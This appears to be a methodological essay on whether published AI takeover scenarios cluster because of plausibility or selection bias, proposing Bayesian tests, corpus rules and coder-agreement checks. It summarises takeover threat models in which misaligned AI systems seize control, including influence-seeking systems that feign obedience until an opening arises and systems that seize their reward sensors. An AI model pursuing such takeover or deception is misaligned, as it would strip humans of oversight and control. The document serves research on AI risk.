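# Testing whether AI takeover scenarios cluster because of plausibility or selection bias

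## What clusters in AI takeover scenarios, and why it needs explaining

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. None has occurred, so people who study the risk work largely with scenarios, which are written accounts that start from assumptions about how AI develops and trace how a takeover could follow. Researchers, philosophers and policy institutes have published them since the 2000s.

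Many published AI takeover scenarios share the same few combinations of assumptions, while other combinations appear in one scenario or none. The neglected combinations may describe takeovers that are unlikely or impossible, or writers may have left them out for reasons that have little to do with how likely they are.

A variable is any feature on which scenarios can differ, such as whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. The scenario space is every combination of values that a chosen set of variables can take, and a cell is one such combination. For example, three variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, one of which is "sudden progress, many AI systems, inner misalignment". A dense cell holds many published scenarios, and a sparse cell holds few or none. Nine yes-or-no variables already give 512 cells, more than anyone will write scenarios for, so some sparseness is inevitable,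 and the pattern of dense and sparse cells is the part that needs explaining.

### Seven scenarios and the variables that separate them

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven prominent AI takeover scenarios, partly because they found it hard to see how the scenarios were related. Three variables were enough to distinguish all seven.

Speed refers to whether AI capabilities jump over a very short period, much faster than past progress would suggest. Polarity refers to whether one AI system takes over (a unipolar takeover) or several do (a multipolar one). Alignment concerns where the systems' undesirable goals come from. Developers train a system against an objective, a formula that scores its behaviour. In outer misalignment, the objective itself is wrong. For example, if developers reward a policing system for reducing reported crime, it may learn to suppress the reports. In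 inner misalignment, the system acquires a goal other than the training objective. This can happen because certain subgoals, such as gaining influence, help a system score well on many objectives, and training may favour systems that pursue influence for its own sake. Clarke and Martin compare this to human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who care about many other things. They also treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree, so dividing cases into outer and inner misalignment simplifies their view.

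They list six further variables: how agentic the systems are, how general their abilities are, how strongly competition pushes people to deploy dangerous systems, when and how the takeover becomes irreversible, how similar the systems are to one another, and whether they cooperate or fight.

| Scenario | What happens | Speed | Systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box (familiar from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*) | One system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and seizes control. | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
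| Flash economy (Andrew Critch) | Within months several systems become superintelligent, divide the world among themselves and use up what humans need to live. | Sudden | Several | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Paul Christiano) | People delegate ever more to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for human aims, and lose control at no identifiable moment. | Incremental | Several | Outer |
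| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Developers reward systems for making the world look good to human judges, and the systems end up seizing the sensors. | Incremental | Several | Outer |
| Production Web (Critch) | Systems that maximise output consume drinking water, oxygen and other things that humans need and machines do not. | Incremental | Several | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Influence-seeking systems behave obediently until a war, disaster or cyberattack gives them an opening. | Incremental | Several | Inner |
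| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Daniel Kokotajlo) | One AI among many puts more resources into improving itself, pulls ahead and defeats all opposition. | Incremental | One | Outer or inner |

Three of the seven stories combine incremental progress, several systems and outer misalignment, and none combines sudden progress with several inner-misaligned systems. However, seven stories are too few to support much of a conclusion.

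### The variables that never vary

All seven scenarios in the table involve AI systems that are both agentic and general, so these traits don't distinguish one scenario from another. Clarke and Martin call a system agentic if it has large-scale objectives in the physical world and can carry out long-term plans for reaching them on its own. A generally capable system performs well across many domains, while a narrow one does so in only a few. Clarke and Martin think the systems are agentic and general even in the first part of "What failure looks like", where people keep delegating and nobody seizes power.

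The scenarios therefore cluster most strongly on agency and generality, which are not among the three main variables. Adding these two, with two values each, enlarges the space from 8 cells to 32. All seven scenarios fall within the 8 cells where both are high, and the other 24 are empty.

Clarke and Martin addressed the gap in a footnote. They wrote that takeovers by agentic but narrow AI did not seem to have been discussed much, and they invited people to write about them. They judged takeovers by non-agentic AI implausible because such systems are by definition worse than humans at planning for the future, and it is hard to imagine them taking control of it. They therefore attributed one empty region to neglect and the neighbouring one to implausibility. Both explanations may be right, but they rest on two people's judgment, and readers cannot check them from the footnote.

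The case against non-agentic takeover is weaker than it looks. A scenario may be hard to imagine because it is unlikely, or because few people have tried and no earlier story has supplied the details. In a companion piece on the social and technical conditions for takeover, Clarke and Martin also allow that people might hand control directly to AI systems. A system given control this way needs much less planning ability than one that must defeat human opposition. Their definition also requires systems with goals, which excludes many non-agentic scenarios regardless of how likely they are.

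Other writers start from similar premises. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several things that researchers mean by alignment, one of which is takeover avoidance. In that sense, a misaligned system is one that optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Writers who start from this definition will write about optimisers, so their scenarios will all involve agentic AI, however likely a non-agentic catastrophe is.

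The companion piece contains a narrow AI takeover scenario, which Clarke and Martin reached by assuming that a takeover requires very little capability. One system, hardly more capable than its rivals overall, has a single strong advantage (exceptional manipulation, a specific deadly technology or skill at cyberattack) and uses it to subvert the rest of the world. The scenario requires human society to have a weakness that a narrow system can exploit, and someone to find that weakness without the help of general AI. Two people could fill part of the gap in the scenarios by changing one assumption, so neglect is a credible reason for it. The scenario's likelihood still depends on whether such a weakness exists, which remains an open question.

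### Three possible sources of the clusters

According to the plausibility explanation, some cells are sparse because such takeovers are unlikely or contradictory. People who write about AI risk generally hope to describe something that could happen, and they may concentrate on what they have reason to think likely. Many of them may have considered a sparse cell and dropped it. For example, sudden progress is hard to combine with many systems. If one project's capabilities jump within days, its rivals have almost no time to copy the advance, so a single system tends to end up ahead. Critch's Flash economy avoids this by stretching the jump over several months, long enough for the capabilities to spread. A cell that needs an extra condition like this should have fewer stories than its neighbours, and the shortage would then be evidence that such takeovers are less likely.

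The selection explanation attributes sparse cells to what people write, publish and repeat. Writers may follow earlier stories, which supply a plot, a vocabulary and readers who already accept the premises. They may also prefer drama, and a machine seizing power overnight is more dramatic than a decades-long loss of influence. Advocates may pick whichever scenario best supports the policy they want. Authors may leave out some routes to takeover, such as an engineered pathogen, or keep them vague to avoid publishing dangerous detail.

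Both explanations can be true of the same set of stories, and the makers of some scenario sets for governments have described sorting on both grounds. These sets deal with the future of AI in general, so they are better evidence of how people select scenarios than of anything particular to takeover. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) recounts how officials built an earlier set in 2023. They began with 32 combinations of five uncertainties and removed 19 as implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted for the five scenarios they found most diverse and informative, which eliminated another 8. A reader who saw only the five finished stories could not tell which combinations were removed for which reason.

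The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published its reasons for excluding some scenarios. Its team combined nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, and discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They rejected an AI arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. They also left out the combination of powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because they considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. They concede that people can differ on what is plausible.

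Readers of the finished set can easily miss such choices. The paper version of the project, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), presents the five scenarios as a map of plausible futures, and someone who knows only that description may well assume that a missing future is implausible. On the project's main page, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the team explains that it also picked scenarios for being diverse and thought-provoking.

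The same project shows how one scenario can influence another. The team took early ideas about which parameters to track from *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. For upper limits on computing power it used *AI 2027*, a later scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, and he and his colleague Eli Lifland were among the project's expert reviewers. The team also joined an informal network whose members criticise one another's scenarios. All this is good practice and presumably catches mistakes, but it means that separate scenario sets are not independent evidence. If five groups arrive at the same plot after reading one another's drafts, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

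Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the text, and people directed and checked it. The report warns that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into correlated errors, and that optimistic or pessimistic narratives may reinforce themselves. The report argues for this mechanism without measuring it, so it shows that selection could produce clusters but not how large they would be.

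Clusters can also come from the choice of variables. Clarke and Martin kept speed, polarity and alignment as their main variables because those three separate the stories they were comparing. Variables chosen for that purpose will tend to spread the known stories out, and other variables would group them differently.

Two careful people could classify the same scenario differently if they mean different things by "speed." Clarke and Martin mean the speed of AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the speed of the takeover itself, contrasting conventional accounts, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with a newer class of scenarios about gradual disempowerment, in which advanced AI disrupts society incrementally. The second part of *What failure looks like* is slow in the first sense, since capabilities grow incrementally, but sudden in the second, since control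 is lost in a rapid cascade of failures.

Scenarios are similarly hard to classify by alignment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists a gradual takeover by *aligned* AI among the catastrophic risks. Each system does what its human users intend, but competition and coordination failures drive people to transfer more and more power to AI, until human feedback and control no longer reach the systems that run society. This case fits neither outer nor inner misalignment, so anyone classifying the scenarios must force it into the wrong category, add a new one, or leave it out.

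Some scenarios are also hard to classify by polarity. In the Centre for Future Generations' only ending about loss of control, many AI systems with clashing goals bargain behind the scenes, then build a single successor to replace them all.

The definition of takeover is also a choice, and it determines which scenarios can be included. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) separates takeover from misalignment. Once transformative AI exists, AI takes over with probability *p*₂, and given a takeover, its goals are misaligned with probability *p*₃. A takeover by well-aligned AI therefore has probability *p*₂(1 − *p*₃), which may be well above zero. Clarke and Martin's definition excludes that outcome, so its absence from their table is not evidence about either plausibility or selection.

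### What depends on the answer

Governments use scenarios to decide what to prepare for. The Government Office for Science hopes its set will serve as a shared baseline across the British government, so a danger missing from it could be missing from many departments' plans. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for. A sparse cell will often meet the last condition, since people seldom prepare for what nobody has described. The explanations for the clustering differ on whether such a cell is also plausible.

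The two possible mistakes have different consequences. If selection emptied a cell, a few new stories would easily fill it, and Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommends imagining a wider range of futures to reduce surprises. If the cell is empty because such a takeover could hardly happen, preparing for it would take money and attention away from likelier dangers. In the case of narrow AI, a government that expects a takeover only from general agents will watch the most broadly capable systems and might never test a specialised system for cyberattack or manipulation.

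## Deciding in advance what each result would show

If writers covered every cell in proportion to its likelihood, counting stories would be enough. They may not, so a test has to keep track of two quantities for each cell. Plausibility, *p*, is the probability that a takeover, if one happens, takes the form the cell describes. Writing propensity, *w*, is the chance that someone writes and publishes a scenario of given plausibility. The expected number of published stories in a cell is proportional to the product of the two:

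expected stories = *k* × *p* × *w*

The constant *k* reflects how much scenario writing there is overall. It is the same for every cell, so it cancels in the ratio of two cells' expected counts, which equals the ratio of their plausibilities times the ratio of their propensities.

### Why counts alone cannot separate the two

Suppose a dense cell holds twelve stories and a sparse cell holds one. Many pairs of ratios fit these counts equally well.

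| Plausibility, dense to sparse | Writing propensity, dense to sparse | Expected stories, dense to sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:1 | 1:1 | 12:1 |
| 1.5:1 | 8:1 | 12:1 |
| 1:1 | 12:1 | 12:1 |
| 1:2 | 24:1 | 12:1 |

The top row is the pure plausibility explanation, and the 1:1 row is the pure selection explanation. In the bottom row, the sparse cell is twice as plausible as the dense one, but writers still neglect it. Choosing between the rows requires a separate measure of plausibility, because a larger collection of stories, with 120 against 10, would still fit all four. If the measured plausibility ratio is 1.5:1, the implied propensity ratio is 8:1 (12 ÷ 1.5).

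The 12:1 ratio is very uncertain. If stories appeared independently, counts of twelve and one would be compatible, at the 95% level, with an underlying ratio anywhere from about 1.8:1 to more than 500:1. If the underlying ratio is near 1.8:1, a plausibility ratio of 1.5:1 leaves almost nothing for selection to explain. Writers also borrow from one another, so the range is wider still.

Writing propensity covers more than writers' tastes. People may hold back a scenario they privately find sensible because, as *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it, raising it can seem "fantastical or aberrant". Whoever collects the scenarios also filters them. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for both, but excluded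 human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. Anyone who sorted those twelve scenarios into cells would find the disempowerment cells empty, however plausible disempowerment is.

### The same problem in ecology

Ecologists often work from museum specimens and public sightings, which show where people saw a species but not where they looked and found nothing. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) gives the example of koala sightings, which will cluster near roads because observers tend to stay there. The sightings alone can't show whether koalas avoid roads.

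The standard model of species records has the same form as the one for stories. In *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014) treated the density of records at a place as the true density of the species times the chance that an observer records an individual there. If trees were twice as common everywhere and observers half as likely to record each one, the records would look the same, and collecting more of them would not reveal the difference. For eucalypts in south-eastern Australia, they estimated that observers recorded about 3 trees in 1,000 near Sydney and about 3 in 10 million in the rugged inland, a ten-thousandfold difference. The comparison with writers is loose, but a propensity ratio of 8:1 or 12:1 is modest next to that.

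One way to correct for observer bias is to model its causes, such as distance from a road, but this works only when those causes are distinct from the causes of abundance. It fails with rugged terrain, for example, which affects how well a tree grows and also keeps observers away. The main variables in AI takeover scenarios have the same problem. Sudden progress makes a story more dramatic, so people are more likely to write it, and it may also make takeover easier, which would make the scenario more plausible. No statistical adjustment to the counts can separate these two effects.

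Another way is to use records from several years. In *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability*, Mottier, Lang and colleagues (2026) simulated twenty years of sightings from known values and then tried to recover those values. The overall levels of abundance and observation were the hardest to estimate, particularly because observers recorded only a small share of the animals. Even five years of data improved the estimates considerably, but only when the model assumed that observation levels were similar across years. Without that assumption, some estimates were off by more than 100%, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

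The history of the scenario literature could be used in the same way. The conventional accounts of sudden takeover that *Why do we need social singularity?* lists begin in 2008, while the two gradual disempowerment scenarios it examines both date from 2025, so writers have started to cover a thinly covered region. If gradual takeover was as plausible in 2008 as in 2025, the change must come from how inclined people were to write about it. But this inference is weak, because AI systems changed a great deal over those years and writers may have had good reason to revise their view of what was likely.

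### What makes a second measure useful

Hefley (2013), in *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data*, concludes that the chance of detection has to be estimated from auxiliary data, because sightings carry no information about it. Fithian and colleagues note that when bias and true effects are nearly inseparable, a small quantity of unbiased survey data "can go a long way". They also pooled 36 species, assuming that the bias depends more on observers than on trees, so that a place undersampled for one species is undersampled for the others by about the same factor. For scenarios, this suggests measuring plausibility carefully in a few cells, estimating how much writers favour drama or familiar plots there, and applying the same correction elsewhere. The correction would be wrong if writers' preferences varied across the scenario space.

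The second measure's errors must not come from the same stories. Suppose one scenario appears in 12 times as many stories as another but is only 1.5 times as plausible. If survey respondents judge likelihood by how many stories they can remember, they will answer something like 12:1. Dividing 12 by 12 then gives a propensity ratio of 1:1, which hides the selection that produced most of the gap. If respondents instead gave equal weight to their own judgment and to remembered stories (taking the geometric mean of 1.5 and 12), they would answer about 4.2:1, and the implied propensity ratio would be 2.8:1 instead of 8:1.

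Economists have used the same idea to measure publication bias. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) compares published experiments with systematic replications of them. Without selection, a significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as an insignificant original with a significant replication. Any imbalance between the two patterns shows how much more likely journals were to publish significant results than insignificant ones. In experimental economics and psychology, they were more than 30 times as likely. Like the division above, this method gives only relative chances of publication.

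It also requires that selection acted on the original result and not on the replication. Andrews and Kasy warn that this may fail when researchers publish replications mainly to debunk earlier work. Here a story commissioned for a sparse cell serves as the replication, so the condition fails if commissioners release such stories only when they turn out well.

### What each explanation predicts

A result counts as evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. The table lists the results to expect for a sparse cell. Its last column marks results that both explanations predict, which give little or no help in deciding between them.

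| Test | Expected if the cell is implausible | Expected if selection emptied it | Predicted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting stories and measuring clusters | Writers who had little contact with one another avoid the same cell. | The clusters follow shared authors, citations and networks. | Strong clustering in itself |
| Screening for contradictions | Two of the cell's assumptions contradict each other. | The cell passes. | A pass, to some extent, since a consistent cell can still be improbable |
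| Comparing with climate scenarios | The scenarios that climate modellers neglected prove unlikely. | The neglected scenarios prove about as likely as the popular ones. | A mixture, and any result bears on AI only by analogy |
| Asking experts for probabilities | Experts rate the cell far below the dense ones. | Experts rate it close to the dense ones, or put much of their probability on "other scenarios". | Low ratings from experts who know the published stories well |
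| Commissioning a story | The writer needs extra assumptions, and blind judges rate the story low. | Blind judges rate it as high as new stories for dense cells. | A writer manages to produce some story |
| Free generation: asking a language model for any takeover story | The model returns to the dense cells. | The model returns to the dense cells. | The whole result |
| Directed generation: asking a model for a story that fits the cell | The stories are strained, or drift back towards a dense cell. | The stories hold together as well as those for dense cells. | A fluent story, since models write fluently about almost anything |
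| Checking incidents and past predictions | Real incidents resemble the dense cells. | Some incidents resemble the sparse cell. | No incidents in a cell that requires abilities no system yet has |

The clustering itself can't show which explanation is right, because both were proposed to explain it. Low expert ratings for a sparse cell are not decisive evidence that its scenarios are implausible, since an expert who has spent years reading about a single superintelligence seizing control may find other takeovers hard to picture for that reason alone. High ratings for a sparse cell are stronger evidence of selection bias, because they go against what the expert has read.

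The climate scenario results help estimate how often selection bias leaves cells empty when experts write scenarios, which affects the prior odds that it explains an empty AI cell. Because they come from a different field, they cannot show whether a particular AI cell is plausible.

### An update with invented numbers

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

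Applying the method to a single cell requires a cutoff between the two explanations. In this example, the selection explanation holds if the cell is at least half as plausible as the dense ones, and the plausibility explanation holds otherwise. The starting odds are even, and every number in the table is invented to show the method.

| Result | Probability under selection | Probability under plausibility | Likelihood ratio | Odds for selection |
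|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1:1 |
| Survey respondents rate the sparse cell close to the dense ones. | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 3:1 |
| Blind judges rate its commissioned story as high as the others. | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 | 6:1 |
| A language model, asked for any takeover story, repeats the cluster. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 6:1 |

Odds of 6:1 correspond to a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that selection emptied the cell.

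A high survey rating has a probability of only 0.6 under selection because respondents who know the published stories might rate the cell low even when it is plausible. A low rating would have a probability of 0.4 under selection and 0.8 under plausibility, so it would halve the odds for selection, whereas a high rating would triple them. If the judges also rated the commissioned story low, the ratio for their verdict would be 0.3 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46, and the two low ratings together would reduce the probability of selection to about 19%.

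The language model's result has a likelihood ratio of 1 because a model trained on text that includes the published scenarios will tend to reproduce their clusters whether or not the missing takeovers are plausible. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes 2020) reviews formal models of unreliable sources, including one in which the source acts like a broken instrument that gives the same reading whatever is true, so the reading has a likelihood ratio of 1. If someone took the language model's repetition of the cluster as a sign that the missing takeovers are implausible and gave it a ratio of one third, the odds that they are plausible would wrongly drop from 6:1 to 2:1, and the probability from 86% to 67%.

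### When the measures share their errors

Multiplying ratios in this way assumes that the results are independent of one another, given whichever explanation is true. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give the example of two friends who both predict a thunderstorm. If both heard the same radio forecast, treating their predictions as separate evidence counts the forecast twice. Sources can depend on one another because they share evidence, confer, or have a common background such as training. Experts on AI takeover, who read and review one another's scenarios, often do all three.

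Suppose the blind judges were also the survey respondents. If they rated the sparse cell high in the survey, they are likely to rate its story high too, under either explanation. The probabilities of a high rating might rise from 0.7 and 0.35 to 0.85 and 0.65, which would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.3. The odds would then be 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 to 1, a probability of about 80%. The judges' ratings would still add some evidence, because they have now read an actual story, but much less than a fresh panel's would.

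Adding more experts of the same kind does not fix this. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. When *n* equally accurate estimates have errors with a pairwise correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two.

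The adjusted ratio is hard to choose exactly. Pilditch and colleagues argue that people's intuitions about how much dependence matters are unreliable, and that current Bayesian methods cannot represent sources who all talk to one another in a network, as AI forecasters do. Independent evidence is not always stronger. Landes describes models in which two agreeing results from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more than agreeing results from two instruments, because the repetition raises confidence that the instrument works. But in a small field with a shared reading list, the main danger is counting the same opinion several times.

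Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most valuable work) has yet come due, so nobody can tell how accurate the forecasters are. The same is true of takeover probabilities. Anyone filling in a table like the one above has to guess the probabilities of each result, and should try several sets of guesses to see whether the conclusion changes.

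### Four verdicts for a cell

A cell is contradictory if two of its assumptions cannot both hold. Its plausibility is then zero, so its expected count is zero whatever the writing propensity. This is the only case that needs no estimate of propensity. The conclusion depends on correctly judging that the assumptions conflict, and Critch's Flash economy showed that a pair that looks incompatible may not be.

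A consistent cell is "judged improbable" if it scores well below the dense cells on measures independent of the published stories. The label includes "judged" because experts may be wrong about events that have never happened. If the cell scores close to the dense cells on those measures, it is "plausible but unwritten", and the remaining shortage of stories comes from writing propensity. A cell is "undetermined" when the evidence is missing, the measures disagree, or they share so many errors that they amount to a single measure.

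These verdicts need numerical boundaries. A probability of selection above 80% could mean plausible but unwritten, one below 20% could mean judged improbable, and anything between could be undetermined. With these thresholds, the example's 86% means plausible but unwritten, but the corrected figure, 3.9 ÷ 4.9 or 79.6%, leaves the cell undetermined. Any thresholds would be arbitrary, but the example shows that reusing a panel can change the verdict. If the survey had favoured selection and a fresh panel of judges had not, the probability would have been about 58%, also undetermined.

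Each cell needs its own verdict because the plausibility of a scenario and the likelihood that someone writes about it both vary from cell to cell. Clarke and Martin already gave different reasons for the gaps at non-agentic and narrow AI. A full test might find, for example, that of twenty sparse cells, six are contradictory, five are judged improbable, four are plausible but unwritten, and five are undetermined. Neither plausibility nor selection alone would then explain the clustering as a whole, and planners would learn more from the list of verdicts.

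Both explanations can also be true of the same cell. If a 12:1 gap in story counts reflects a plausibility ratio of 1.5:1 and a propensity ratio of 8:1, the sparse cell is somewhat less likely and writers also neglect it. Selection then accounts for about five-sixths of the gap on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up. The dividing line used in the update, half as plausible as the dense cells, doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, so a reported verdict should include the estimated ratios.

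### Registering the predictions beforehand

Registering a prediction means publishing it, with a date, before collecting the data. This matters because someone who already favours an explanation can fit almost any result to it afterwards. If experts rate a sparse cell low, someone who favours selection bias can reply that the experts have read too many of the usual stories, and if they rate it high, someone who favours plausibility can reply that the survey invited them to be imaginative. Both replies may be correct, but researchers should decide how much weight to give them when setting the probabilities, before they know the results.

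The record should name the cells under test and define the variables, since redefining a variable can split a sparse cell in two or merge it with a dense neighbour. It should state the probability of every possible result under each explanation, the reduction for shared errors, and the thresholds for the verdicts. People who favour each explanation should agree on these numbers where possible and register two sets where they cannot. A result that moves both sides in the same direction is then much harder to dismiss.

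Registration also exposes tests that nobody reports. Andrews and Kasy distinguish a literature in which unpublished studies are invisible from one in which preregistration shows that they exist, even if their results stay unknown. Suppose a group commissions ten stories for sparse cells and releases only the three that judges liked. Readers will think that sparse cells are easy to fill convincingly. If the group had registered all ten, readers would know that seven were missing and could ask what happened to them.

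## Collecting the scenarios and measuring how clustered they are

A corpus is the set of published scenarios that researchers classify and count. Nobody seems to have built one for AI takeover using a repeatable search and two people classifying every scenario separately. But several partial collections exist, and their compilers ran into most of the problems that a full corpus would raise.

### Where to search

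Researchers first need a sampling frame, the list of places they will search. For academic papers, they can do a systematic review, fixing the field, period and search terms beforehand so that others can repeat the search. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a decade of computing research this way and found 59 studies that used scenario methods.

A search of journals would miss many takeover scenarios, since writers often post them on forums or publish them through think tanks. LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, has a tag for such stories called *AI Risk Concrete Stories*. The tagged posts include *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, which a user called joshc posted in February 2025, and a 2023 post about whether GPT-5 will be able to improve itself. The list is a good place to start, but it contains only what users thought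 to tag, and some entries are much more prominent than others. The takeover story had 426 points from readers and the GPT-5 post had 18. Someone who collects whatever is easiest to find will probably fill the dense cells first and may stop before reaching the sparse ones.

A current corpus would need at least these scenarios from 2025 and 2026:

- *AI 2027* (April 2025), from Kokotajlo's organisation.
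- *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (February 2025).
- The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (July 2025), which include an ending about loss of control.
- The two gradual disempowerment scenarios of 2025.
- The Government Office for Science set of 2026.
- CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025.
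- Globaia's *How It Could Go* (2026), a website that maps 34 futures, eight of them routes to an AI takeover.

Whether to include fiction is harder to decide. Novelists need characters and conflict, so they tend to write different scenarios from policy researchers, but their plots may also have shaped what researchers imagine. *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, a collection by the research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, combines mainstream entertainment with stories written to explore ideas about AI. The group found the mainstream works partly by asking on social media, which favours well-known ones. A corpus can include fiction if coders label it and researchers count it separately, so that they can check whether fiction and nonfiction cluster in the same cells.

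### What counts as a scenario

Stix and colleagues' inclusion rule is a useful model. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it narrated in detail the events leading to an outcome, or gave an abstract but highly detailed argument for how an AI system could cause it. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control from laws and expert reports, then narrowed these to the 12 with enough detail to estimate the economic cost of the outcome.

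Because of the cost requirement, a count of clusters among the 12 scenarios would partly measure how easily economists can put a figure on each outcome. Human extinction is easy to price because it affects everybody, and it is the largest group, with 4 of the 12 scenarios. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this ease of pricing may distort the result.

Even so, extinction scenarios were less common than scenarios of severe but containable harm, and Stix and colleagues suggest two reasons. Extinction stories are hard to tell clearly because they depend on so many unknowns, and there may not be many ways to reach extinction. The first reason would lower the scenarios' writing propensity, and the second would lower their plausibility. We can't tell from their collection how much each contributes.

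Researchers should include any text that describes an AI takeover and explains how it comes about, regardless of how plausible it is. AI Impacts generally includes a work if it contains enough that is "plausible or correctly evocative", and Globaia describes every point on its map as a plausible future. Selecting for plausibility makes sense when recommending reading, but in a corpus it would leave some cells empty because the compiler found those scenarios implausible, and the empty cells would then seem to confirm the compiler's opinion. Researchers should also list the texts they rejected, with reasons, so that others can add back the borderline cases.

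### Retellings and shared openings

*AI 2027* has its own website, and Kokotajlo introduced it in a post on LessWrong. A user named Manuel then linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, copying a summary from the website and Kokotajlo's introduction from LessWrong. Someone searching carelessly would record these as three scenarios. The simplest rule is to count a story once, at its first publication, and to treat a later version as new only if it changes the value of at least one variable.

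The number of retellings is still worth recording, because a count of distinct stories reflects only what writers have thought of, not what they repeat. If a cell holds 10% of the distinct stories but 40% of the tellings, repetition has made it look much denser than it is.

Scenarios from the same set may not be independent. For example, some of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios share an opening and diverge only when a distinctive event occurs. Five branches of one set therefore provide less information than five stories by separate writers. Researchers can check how much this matters by repeating the count with one scenario drawn at random from each set.

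Some people also contributed to more than one set of scenarios. Kokotajlo wrote scenarios, reviewed the Centre's, and gave Sarma and colleagues feedback on their report. Experts from CIGI also reviewed the Centre's scenarios. Sometimes such links can't be traced, as with CIGI's workshop of about 30 participants, which was held under the Chatham House Rule. The rule lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

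### The coding sheet

Coders read each scenario and assign it a value on every variable. Their sheet needs columns for the variables and for where the scenario came from.

| Column | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Origin | Authors, reviewers, and earlier scenarios that the text cites |
| Dates | When the authors wrote it and when it appeared |
| Drafting | People, a language model, or both |
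| Form | Argument, forecast, planning scenario or fiction |
| Basis | The original text or somebody's summary |
| Speed | Sudden, incremental, not stated |
| Systems | One, several, not stated |
| Misalignment | Outer, inner, both, neither, not stated |
| Agency and generality | High, low, not stated (one column each) |

Scenarios can be published years after they are developed. The Government Office for Science developed its earlier set in 2023 and published it in 2025, so a study of how writing changed over time would date it two years late if it used the publication date. The drafting column is necessary because texts like Sarma and colleagues' report, which three language models mostly wrote, may repeat the clusters in the models' training data.

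The basis column guards against mistakes that coders pick up from summaries. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey of arguments about how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, took its summaries from a newsletter wherever it could. This saves time, but two coders who rely on the same summary will share its mistakes, and their agreement will look more reliable than it is.

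Each value also needs a written threshold. The Centre for Future Generations gives good examples, such as its threefold speed-up for automated AI research, but its definitions are not always consistent. Its table defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but when the team explains why it dropped certain combinations, it describes the same parameter as a lead of at least one year. Two coders relying on different passages would give opposite answers about the same scenario.

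Coders may not be able to code some features reliably. Stix and colleagues sorted their scenarios by outcome because most involved several mechanisms, often cascading, that they found largely impossible to separate consistently. The variables in takeover scenarios mostly concern mechanisms, so coders will probably disagree.

### Measuring agreement between two coders

Two coders should work separately and compare their sheets only when both have finished. The percentage of matching answers overstates their agreement, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

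κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each coder uses each value. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders classify 30 stories by whether one AI system or several take over. Both answer "several" for 18 stories and "one" for 6, and they disagree on the other 6, three in each direction. They agree on 24 of 30, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each answers "several" 70% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Researchers usually call this moderate agreement, and many would rewrite the definition and code the stories again.

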